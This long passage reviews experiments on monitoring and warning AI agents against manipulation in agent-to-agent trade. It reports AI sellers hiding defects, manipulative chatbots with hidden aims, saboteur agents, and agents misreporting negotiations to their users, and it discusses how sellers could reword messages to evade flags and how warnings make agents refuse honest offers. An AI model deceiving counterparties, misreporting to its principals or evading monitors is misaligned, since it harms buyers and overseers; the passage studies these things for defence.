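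The monitor sent 103 alerts over those 100 negotiations, but 59 still ended in a sale. Even with the monitor running, the smallest buyer, a 2-billion-parameter model, bought the car from the largest Qwen seller more than half of the time. The car was worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500 (its book value minus the repair cost), and many buyers with a monitor paid well above a fair price. A buyer as capable as the largest Qwen seller accepted a poor deal in only about 13% of negotiations. A stronger buyer might also do better without alerts, but the researchers suspect that the weak buyers lacked the bargaining skill to use them.

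The researchers also tried telling the seller that a monitor might be reading its messages and reasoning. Negotiations without a sale rose again, from 41 to 56 in 100, which is only just more than chance would readily produce. Alerts rose from 103 to 109, too small a change to mean anything. The seller evidently did not become more honest overall, although in some negotiations it gave up and admitted that it had been lying. A few such confessions could account for part of the rise in negotiations without a sale.

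Every seller in this experiment was hiding a serious defect, which makes the warnings look more useful than they would if some sellers were honest. A buyer that refused to deal after any alert, even a wrong one, would have been right to refuse every time. In the audit of 60 alerts, 20 per seller, 18 were correct for the largest Qwen seller and 19 for Kimi K2.6, but only 13 for the smallest seller, whose messages were sometimes incoherent. The monitor also had access to the seller's private reasoning, which the office buying the screens would not normally have.

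### Private advice from a warden

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a monitor much closer to the one the office could run. Their "warden" is an ordinary language model that protects one party to the conversation, either a person or an agent. It reads both parties' messages but not their private reasoning. After each message from the other party, it either stays silent or sends the protected party a private note of two or three sentences, recommending one action. Its instructions are to look for tactics such as false urgency, impersonated authority and guilt, and to say nothing about requests that seem routine.

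In the experiment with people, 120 participants each made four decisions after talking to an AI assistant: which candidate to hire, how much of their computer to open to a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee, and in the other two it was honest. Half of the experiment ran with a warden and half without.

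| Decision | Fall in the manipulator's success rate with a warden |
|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points |
| File access | 39 points |
| Board strategy | 38 points |
| Hiring | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

Overall, the manipulator got its way in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. Each row of the table covers only about 30 conversations with a warden and 30 without, so the weak result for hiring may be due to chance. It may also be because job candidates are harder to compare in two or three sentences. In other tasks, the warden could point out that a website project does not need access to someone's whole home directory, or that one fund had the best expected return.

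The researchers then replaced the people with AI agents and ran thousands of simulated conversations in 14 settings, including one in which a sales agent pushed a charity towards a subscription it did not need. In the main comparison, the manipulator was the strongest of three models in the same developer's family and the target was the weakest. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one.

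A warden running on a cheap model did nearly as well as one running on an expensive model. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was the same model as the target, and 10.8% when it was the same model as the manipulator. A weak model watching a conversation can apparently notice manipulation that it would fall for as a participant. The warden only has to look for manipulation, while a participant also has to keep up its side of the conversation and reach a decision.

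Some of this benefit is available without a monitor. Wachowiak and colleagues also tried adding a paragraph to the target's instructions, telling it to watch for urgency, authority claims, guilt and flattery, and to ask for evidence. This worked well, though several wardens worked better. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) similarly found that models were harder to persuade when instructed to check a message's logic and evidence. An office could easily add such a paragraph to its purchasing agent's instructions, so a fair test of a monitor should measure how much protection it adds beyond those instructions.

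### People who could see the tactic and the hidden aim

The most complete disclosure comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, in which 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice while it secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful belief. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true a statement of that belief was, from 0 to 100.

About half the participants saw a notice after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and marked the earlier replies that had used a manipulation tactic. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply showed participants the exact words that used the tactic, the tactic's name, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

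Participants who saw disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, 78% less than the 15.3 points for participants who saw none. The difference of about 12 points has a margin of error of roughly 4 points and did not vary detectably between the eight topics.

These labels came from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, not from the text classifier that the team had abandoned, so the experiment measures how much a near-perfect detector would help. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, so a warning that produced a little resistance would have reduced the pressure in later messages. A seller's agent with a sales target might press harder instead.

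The disclosures changed participants' opinion of the chatbot more than their intention to follow its advice. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions was 5.0 without disclosures and 3.5 with them. Intention to follow its advice was 4.2 without disclosures and 3.2 with them. Participants in the disclosure group offered no resistance in 40.5% of their messages, although that count includes messages they sent before the disclosure appeared. They challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

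### What honest senders lose

Unlike the DISARM experiment, the warden experiments included honest assistants, so they also show how much warnings hinder honest assistants. With a warden present, people made the decision an honest assistant was helping them reach less often, by 8.6 percentage points. For AI agents, the drop was 14.8 points.

The warden's notes show how this happened. When an honest assistant raised doubts about a candidate the participant preferred, the warden called this an attempt to "unseat your decision". When an honest broker kept mentioning the fund with the best expected return, the warden described its question as leading. Some of the lost decisions did little damage. Participants made nervous about file access by the warden usually offered the coding assistant narrower access, such as a single file, instead of refusing to help it. In the board scenario, the warden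 nudged people with an honest assistant towards the better strategy.

These drawbacks matter more when manipulation is rare. The table applies the measured effects to 10,000 conversations, assuming the effects would be the same in ordinary traffic.

| Who receives the warnings | Share of conversations that are manipulative | Manipulations prevented | Good decisions lost | Lost for each one prevented |
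|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1% | 35 | 851 | 24 |
| People | 20% | 700 | 688 | 1 |
| AI agents | 1% | 22 | 1,465 | 66 |
| AI agents | 20% | 446 | 1,184 | 2.7 |

At a base rate of 1%, warning AI agents in this way would be worthwhile only if the average successful manipulation did at least 66 times as much harm as the loss of an average good decision. That may be true for large bank transfers but hardly for computer screens. The calculation may even overstate the warden's benefit, because the targets in the simulation were the weakest models in their families. An agent that already resists manipulation has less to gain from a warning and may still turn down honest offers because of it.

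Better wardens would help stop manipulators while leaving honest agents alone. Among the small models the researchers compared, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced these two goals. Each note also has a risk rating. The warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about manipulators as about honest agents, but medium-risk notes were more common in the honest conversations. An operator might therefore forward only the high-risk notes, although the researchers did not test this.

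General warnings can have the same side effect. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models 196 false notices that asked for passwords, payments or changes to plans, and a genuine counterpart for each. The models could act on a notice with simulated tools, for example by making a payment. In one version of the experiment, the researchers first warned the model about misleading content.

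| Model | Acted on false notices: unwarned, then warned | Acted on genuine notices: unwarned, then warned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29%, 7% | 89%, 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75%, 53% | 96%, 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72%, 52% | 99%, 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83%, 79% | 99%, 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99%, 97% | 100%, 100% |

The warning made Gemini much safer but stopped it from doing about half of its legitimate work, so with equal numbers of false and genuine notices, it blocked more good actions than bad ones. Qwen hardly reacted. Gemma 2 27B came closest to what an operator would want, acting on false notices 20 points less often and on genuine ones 7 points less often. An office that tested the warning on one model and then switched its purchasing agent to another could get a very different result.

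### Tactics, hidden aims and concealed facts

The experiments also differ in what the warning contained, and this may matter as much as who received it.

| Experiment | Who received the warning | What it contained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thinking Out Loud* | AI buyer | That the seller was concealing something, with an explanation | No sale: about 8% to 41% in one pair |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | People | Suspected manipulation, the reason and one thing to do | Manipulator's success: 65.4% to 30.4% |
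| Wachowiak and colleagues | AI agents | The same | Manipulator's success: 34.7% to 12.3% |
| DISARM | People | Tactic and hidden aim | Belief change: 15.3 to 3.3 points |
| *AI Watchdog* | People | Type of manipulation suspected | Followed the AI's steer: 71.7% to 53.7% |

We cannot use the last column to rank the contents of the warnings, since the rows measure different outcomes. In *AI Watchdog*, for example, some people would have picked the hotel the chatbot was pushing even if it had said nothing. The best direct comparison comes from Wachowiak and colleagues, who had the warden send AI agents either its full note or only a notice that the conversation was risky. Manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the target received the full note than when it received only the notice. This test used only some of the model combinations, but it suggests that AI agents respond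 to the content of a warning rather than just becoming cautious whenever they receive one.

The most useful thing to tell an AI buyer is probably a fact the seller has concealed. In the example alert in *Thinking Out Loud*, the monitor quotes the seller's private admission that a shudder in the car is "temporarily masked". A buyer who reads this learns about the defect and can see that the car is worth less without judging the seller's character. The experiment therefore partly measures the value of leaking the seller's secret. A monitor that reads only the messages can't leak such a secret, although it may find useful facts in the buyer's own records.

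Knowing the sender's hidden aim is useful when the sender poses as a neutral adviser, as the chatbot in the DISARM experiment did. Telling the purchasing agent that the other side wants to sell screens would not change anything, because an ordinary seller's aim is obvious.

Naming a tactic is more useful when the agent would otherwise have missed it. The reviewing agents in Smith and colleagues' approval scenarios usually disregard threats without help, so warning them about a threat would add little. Warning them that nobody has produced evidence for the sender's account of how the software runs would give them something to ask about.

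### Before, during or after the conversation

*AI Watchdog* is the only one of these experiments that varied the timing of the warnings. The researchers asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. A classifier checked each exchange, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and named the suspected type. These warnings included the classifier's mistakes, unlike the DISARM labels.

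People who received the warnings during the conversation followed the chatbot's steer 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people with no help. Neither a briefing on manipulation before the conversation nor live warnings that people had to answer in writing before continuing had a significant effect. The rate with the latter was 63.0%. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either. The difference between the two kinds of live warning was not significant.

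Advance warnings may suit AI agents better than people. The paragraph of sceptical instructions and the general warning in *Beyond Belief* both came before the manipulation, and both affected most of the models or scenarios tested. A person may have forgotten a briefing by the fifteenth message, but an agent's instructions usually stay in the text it processes before every reply. This persistence could also explain part of the downside, since the warning applies to every honest message too.

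Late warnings seem to work less well than warnings during the conversation, at least on people, and to undo only part of the manipulation's influence. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim to everyone. Among participants who had seen no disclosures until then, intention to follow the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.6 on the seven-point scale. Among those who had seen disclosures during the conversation, it was already 3.2 before the reveal.

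### Agents that distrust a message and act on it anyway

A warning works only if the agent both believes it and acts on it. Kanaan and colleagues asked each model to rate a notice's credibility from 1 to 7 before deciding what to do. When models rated a false notice 3 or lower, they still carried out its request in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Making the notices look more like scams lowered the ratings by about a point but reduced harmful actions by less than 5 percentage points.

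Much of this obedience was to the user, who in the main experiment directly asked the model to do what the notice said. When the user instead forwarded the notice and asked the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. A purchasing agent with a direct order to buy twenty screens may therefore buy them even after accepting that the seller is dishonest. The office manager could reduce this risk by stating in the order what the agent should do if warned.

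Asking a model to rate credibility seems to help in itself. Without the rating, the models carried out harmful requests 15 percentage points more often on average. Reminding a model of its rating also reduced harmful actions, by 16 points compared with no reminder, but on average this worked no better than the general warning. A monitor might help just by asking the purchasing agent, before it pays, how much it trusts the seller's last message.

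In *AI Watchdog*, live warnings made people less likely to follow the chatbot but did not significantly increase their reporting of manipulative messages, and 80% of participants never reported one. Whether the target can identify manipulation is therefore a poor measure of whether a warning has worked.

An agent that suspects another may also need to know how to respond. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five AI agents negotiate a series of projects, each of which needed four votes to pass. One agent had the secret goal of making every project fail. After each negotiation, the others scored how much they trusted one another and carried those scores into the next. They received no outside warning about the saboteur, but the scores gave them much the same information.

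In one set of games, agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast gave the saboteur their lowest score in at least 91% of assessments, but they reached agreement no more often than agents without scores. Some honest agents expected the saboteur to reject a deal, concluded that it would fail, and voted against it themselves, although it could have passed without the saboteur's vote.

Sarker and colleagues then gave agents the same scores with instructions on how to use them when proposing and voting. The agreement rate rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on how the agents had worked out the scores. The instructions helped much less when the researchers replaced every score with the same neutral value, so the agents needed both the scores and the instructions. The gains were smaller and not significant in another set of games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not benefit significantly from the instructions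 in either set.

This may help explain why some car buyers overpaid after an alert. Their alerts gave the monitor's conclusion that the seller was hiding something and the reasons for it, whereas the warden's notes also recommended an action. An alert about the transmission could have recommended asking for an independent inspection or taking $6,000 off the buyer's highest offer. Nobody has yet tested whether the 2-billion-parameter buyer would have followed that advice.

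## Choosing the response to a flag

A note about the five o'clock deadline leaves the purchasing agent free to buy the screens anyway, as many of the warned car buyers did. The office could respond more firmly by holding the payment, or more mildly by filing the flag for later. Which response, if any, would satisfy premise 7 depends on how likely the flag is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do.

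### From a record to a closed conversation

| Response | What it needs | What it costs if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a record | Storage, and someone to read it later | Little, unless flags count against the seller's reputation |
| Attach a note for the purchasing agent | An agent that can act on advice | The agent may turn down a good offer |
| Require evidence for the claim | A source the seller does not control | A delay, and perhaps a lost sale for an honest seller without proof |
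| Hold the order | Control of the payment tool | The price may rise, or the goods may sell out |
| Pass the case to a person | Somebody available who knows what the office wants | That person's time, plus the delay |
| Remove or rewrite the message | Control of the channel | The agent loses true information |
| End the conversation | Control of the channel | The whole value of the deal |

Notes have the most direct evidence, which comes from the warning experiments. A record can't help with the sale in progress, but a marketplace could use it to spot a seller who claims every day that a promotion ends at five. Wachowiak and colleagues included asking for evidence in the sceptical instructions they gave some of their agents, but did not measure its effect separately. They contrasted their notes with blocking and rewriting, which take the decision away from the person, but did not test either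 of those responses.

Holding an action is already routine in programming, where Anthropic's agent waits for a classifier to check a risky command before running it. For trade between agents, *TessPay* (2026) proposes keeping the buyer's money in escrow until the system has verified proof that the other agent did the work. Escrow would protect the office from a seller that never ships, but not from the unwanted three-year cover, because the seller would deliver what the purchasing agent had agreed to buy.

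Ending a conversation does more harm when the office has few other options. In Smith and colleagues' scheduling scenario, a failed negotiation left both principals without a meeting. Many persuasion negotiations failed after the sender rejected a compromise slot that the receiving agent had offered. A buyer with fifty other sellers to choose from loses far less by ending a negotiation.

### What a person adds

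*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of passing a case to a person. It reports 11,200 negotiations over things like a bicycle, a used car and camping supplies. In some, one agent could consult a simulated user while bargaining and needed that user's consent to close the deal. Its payouts were 13.7% higher on average than when it worked alone from a written description of the user's preferences. The gain was 35.8% in a simple game about the price of one item but only 1.4% for the used car. Two games in which the sides divided several kinds of goods showed no clear gain.

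A user who answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you" produced no gain, while one who gave real guidance at the start and then became passive produced about half the gain. An office manager who approves flagged orders without reading them would therefore probably slow the orders down with little benefit.

A monitor that passes a case to the manager should send the seller's original messages, since the purchasing agent's summary may be wrong or may itself contain false urgency. The simulated users saw only what their own agent told them, and in 13% of games the agent misreported the negotiation. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. One agent told its user that it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit.

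Agents with a user present also made inaccurate or otherwise improper statements to their counterpart more often, in 5.5% of games compared with 2.6% for agents without one. Pan and colleagues let agents decide when to consult the user, so their experiment does not show how much a person would help if called in only after a flag.

### When a response is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the harm a response prevents with the harm it does by mistake. Let p be the probability that the flagged conversation is manipulative, L the loss that the response would prevent, and C the cost of responding to an innocent conversation. If the response fully prevents the loss, its expected benefit is pL and its expected cost is (1 − p)C. The operator should act when the benefit is larger, which means when

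p > C / (C + L)

Suppose manipulation would cost the buyer $99. If holding an innocent order costs $1, a hold is worthwhile when the probability of manipulation exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If ending the conversation would lose a good deal worth $99, ending it is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 99/(99 + 99), or 50%. A flag that is right 14% of the time therefore justifies holding the order but not ending the conversation.

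The 575 flags from the earlier example, 80 of them correct, show how much the choice matters.

| Response to all 575 flags | Losses prevented | Cost of mistakes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the order | 80 × $99 = $7,920 | 495 × $1 = $495 | $7,425 gained |
| End the conversation | 80 × $99 = $7,920 | 495 × $99 = $49,005 | $41,085 lost |

The hold would still be barely worthwhile if only one conversation in a thousand were manipulative, in which case 1.6% of flags would be correct. When manipulation is common, the hold costs so little that the operator doesn't need the monitor. Once about 4.6% of all conversations are manipulative, more than 1% of unflagged conversations are manipulative too, so the operator should hold every order.

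Few responses prevent the whole loss. If a hold prevents only 80% of it, L in the formula falls to $79.20, and the threshold for a hold hardly changes. The case for ending the conversation changes much more, because ending has to be compared with a hold. An operator that compares it only with doing nothing will end too many conversations. Compared with a hold, ending would save a further $19.80 when the flag is right and cost a further $98 when it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of manipulation exceeds 98/(98 + 19.80), or about 83%.

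The result also depends on whose costs the operator counts. If the office leaves the seller's lost sale out of C, it will hold orders too often. The 14% is also an average, so an operator that can tell stronger flags from weaker ones should give each its own probability.

### The deadline, the adviser and the trial

A response works best when it addresses what makes the tactic misleading. For the deadline, that means checking whether the price changes after five o'clock. If the seller publishes its promotions, or the marketplace keeps a price history, a program can look this up in seconds. Otherwise the office can wait until after five and check the price then.

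Waiting shows whether the deadline is real, but it can be expensive. If the deadline is real, the office can afford only fifteen more screens and pays $35 extra for each, or $525 in total, not counting the loss from the three it goes without. Suppose that, if the deadline is false, waiting gives the manager time to refuse the three-year cover, which saves $20 on each of eighteen screens, or $360. Waiting is then justified only if the flag has at least a 525/(525 + 360), or about 59%, chance of being right, so a flag with a 14% chance does not justify it. If the seller allows it, a better response might be to place an order before five that the office can cancel the next morning, which keeps the price and gives the manager time to think.

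The purchasing agent should verify the ergonomics adviser's credential through a separate channel. It could find the adviser in a professional register and write to the address listed there, because an address supplied in the seller's message might lead to another agent run by the same seller. The adviser can then say whether the recommendation was for offices like this one and whether it earned a commission. If nobody answers in time, the purchasing agent can ignore the recommendation and compare the screens on their specifications, with almost no downside.

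The response to foot-in-the-door is to judge the latest request afresh against the principal's original instructions. The office could give a second copy of the purchasing agent the manager's instructions, the new offer and the delivery record, but not the conversation. This copy would see that nobody had asked for three-year cover and that the two trial screens were still in a depot. If staff had used the screens and liked them, the office could include their comments, so that the review took account of what they learned from the trial. None of the warning experiments tested this kind of fresh review.

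A monitor should not treat every small concession as the first step of a manipulation tactic. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) had one agent ask another for money in 1,049 games. The second agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as it reasonably could. It went on to give away everything in 4% of games where its first gift was $5 or less, and in 95% of games where its first gift was above $50. Agents inclined to give probably gave more at every stage, so these figures do not show that large first gifts cause later ones. But they offer no sign that small first gifts lead to large ones.

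### What to tell the seller

The office also has to decide how much to tell the seller's agent about the monitor. Announcing it might deter some lies, although the sellers in *Thinking Out Loud* that knew they were being monitored kept hiding the defect. It would also help honest sellers, which could avoid a delay by attaching the terms of a promotion to their first message.

Reporting each flag is riskier, because a dishonest seller's agent could find out which sentence caused it, reword the sentence and try again with the next buyer. A request for evidence reveals less, especially if the office also sends such requests to some sellers it has not flagged.

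That request can also give the seller a simple way to object. An honest seller sends the terms of its promotion, and the order goes ahead. But before a marketplace bans a seller or lowers its rating, it should show the seller the message and the label, let it reply, and have someone other than the monitor decide.

AI agents can write objections so easily that the marketplace might receive one for every flag, whether or not the flag was correct. Asking for documents would discourage empty objections better than asking for arguments would. It would also give the seller's agent less opportunity to persuade the reviewer. Anthropic keeps its programming agent's explanations away from the classifier for the same reason. Objections also need a quick review, because one that succeeds at nine the next morning does not restore a price that expired at five. The marketplace could require that a held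 order keep the price it had when the monitor raised the flag, but the seller would then bear the cost of the delay.

### Whether rewriting is itself interference

A monitor that rewrites messages could delete "This price ends at five o'clock today" and pass on the rest of the offer. The purchasing agent loses nothing if the deadline is false, but if it is true, the agent may order at six, expecting to pay $250, and find that the price is $285. The monitor would have influenced the decision by withholding true and relevant information, which is close to the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

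Rewriting can also leave the two sides with different versions of the offer. The seller's agent sent a deadline that the purchasing agent never received. If they later disagree about the price, each has a record that supports its view.

This is less of a problem when the office filters messages to its own agent, has agreed to the filtering and keeps the originals. A marketplace that earns a share of every sale has a reason to delete whatever might put buyers off, and neither side could easily tell if it did. Adding "the seller has not shown that this deadline is real" next to the original sentence would give much of the same protection without hiding anything.

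### Checking claims without waiting for a flag

Several of these responses would work without a classifier that labels tactics. The office could check every important claim, restrict what its agent may buy, or choose an agent that is hard to persuade. On this rival view, working on one of these measures would do more good than working on recognising persuasive wording.

Smith and colleagues found that deception swayed their reviewing agents far more than threats did, which is a reason to respond to a flag by checking claims. Checking could also become quite cheap. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a market in which a buyer's agent buys evidence in small steps. For a used hatchback, it might pay the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for a fuller pack with diagnostic codes and tyre and brake measurements. It would then pay other companies small fees to find out whether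 the car was stolen or had unpaid finance. At these prices, an agent could check every car it seriously considered.

However, records contain only what somebody wrote down. In one negotiation in *Thinking Out Loud*, the seller noted in its private reasoning that the shudder was "not documented", so a service history might have looked clean. An independent inspection would have been more likely to find the fault.

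Evidence can also be genuine but irrelevant. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) uses an economic model to show that sellers may provide too little verification, but also too much when the evidence mainly makes overcharging look respectable. The office could read a real ergonomics report and still not learn that the screens flicker when connected to a docking station.

*RAILS* (2026) proposes requiring checks before payment, so that no financially significant settlement relies on evidence below a set standard. Someone still has to decide which facts matter before the sale.

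A monitor remains useful when a check takes too much work to do every time. A program can look up a price for every order, but the office cannot call an ergonomist every time an agent mentions one. It could call only about flagged conversations, and a flag that is right 14% of the time would be good enough for that.

### Limiting what an agent may agree to

The case for limits rests mostly on logic. A payment tool that rejects every order above $5,000 will do so however persuasive the seller's agent is. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further by using digitally signed "mandates" to tie a payment to what a person has authorised. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that these signatures do not show that the cart's contents matched what the person asked for, and that they work only where the merchant has adopted the system.

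Neither protection would necessarily stop the sale of the screens. The full order is within the budget, and the three-year cover is within the agent's allowance for extras. A rule against all extras would block the cover, but it would also block a cable that the office needed. Limits protect a principal from the mistakes it foresaw, and each one may block some good purchases.

A limit can also be a required step. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people keep control of critical actions, particularly in high-stakes transactions. Since the agents in their market usually took the first offer, the office could also make the payment tool refuse large orders until the purchasing agent has collected three quotes. This would guard against choosing a seller just because it replied first, as well as against a seller that invented a deadline.

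### Training agents to resist

The best evidence for intervening on the agent that receives a flagged message comes from an experiment by Sadab and colleagues, in which fifteen agents each played against all the others, both holding money and asking for it. The holder's identity accounted for 47% of the variation in how much money changed hands, and the asker's identity for only 2%. Without the three holders that gave away almost nothing and the two models that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, the figures were 22% and 4%.

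The wording of the appeal made little difference. In half the games the asking agent pleaded for one identifiable person, and in the other half for a group of people in a crisis. The messages changed a good deal, but the agents gave 20% of their money when the appeal was for one person and 22% when it was for a group, a gap small enough to be chance.

These games leave out some of what a buyer should worry about, because the asking agents were not allowed to deceive or threaten. The choice of method mattered more in Smith and colleagues' experiments, where some senders had instructions to lie.

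Resistance was easy to teach. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model on 842 replies from games in which two resistant agents had given nothing. The model gave away 95% of its money before training and 1% afterwards, when it refused every request in 98% of its games. Refusing everything works for an agent whose job is to keep $100, but a purchasing agent has to accept some offers, and the game could not measure how many good deals such training would lose.

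*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) proposes a method with a similar risk. The method first trains a model on examples of people resisting persuasion, then rewards the model for changing its opinion as little as possible. An agent trained this way might resist an invented deadline, but it might also ignore an honest seller who warns that its preferred screen flickers.

Teaching an agent to recognise deceivers may avoid that problem. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly sabotage the others. The best version identified both saboteurs in 18 of 25 new AI-generated games, as many as Claude Opus 5.5, while the untrained model did so in 12. The benefit was less certain in 20 games played by people, where the trained model succeeded 7 times and the untrained one 4 or 8 times,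 depending on the prompt. Saad and colleagues did not test the model outside Avalon, and an agent that recognises a deceiver may still comply with its request.

Developers could instead train selling agents not to manipulate, though the office has no control over that. Instructions alone may not be enough. When Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o a standing instruction not to write propaganda and then asked for some, their classifier still labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on neutral articles substantially reduced its output of propaganda.

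Training can also remove resistance by accident. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned another model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 conversations in which it played the persuader and almost never had to refuse anything. As a holder, it then gave away 84% of its money, up from 12%. The usual tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests would miss this change, because nothing in the game was forbidden. A company that trains a model to sell but also uses it to buy should test it as a buyer. In the tournament, how often an agent refused opening requests in 20 games predicted fairly well how its losses in the remaining games compared with other agents'.
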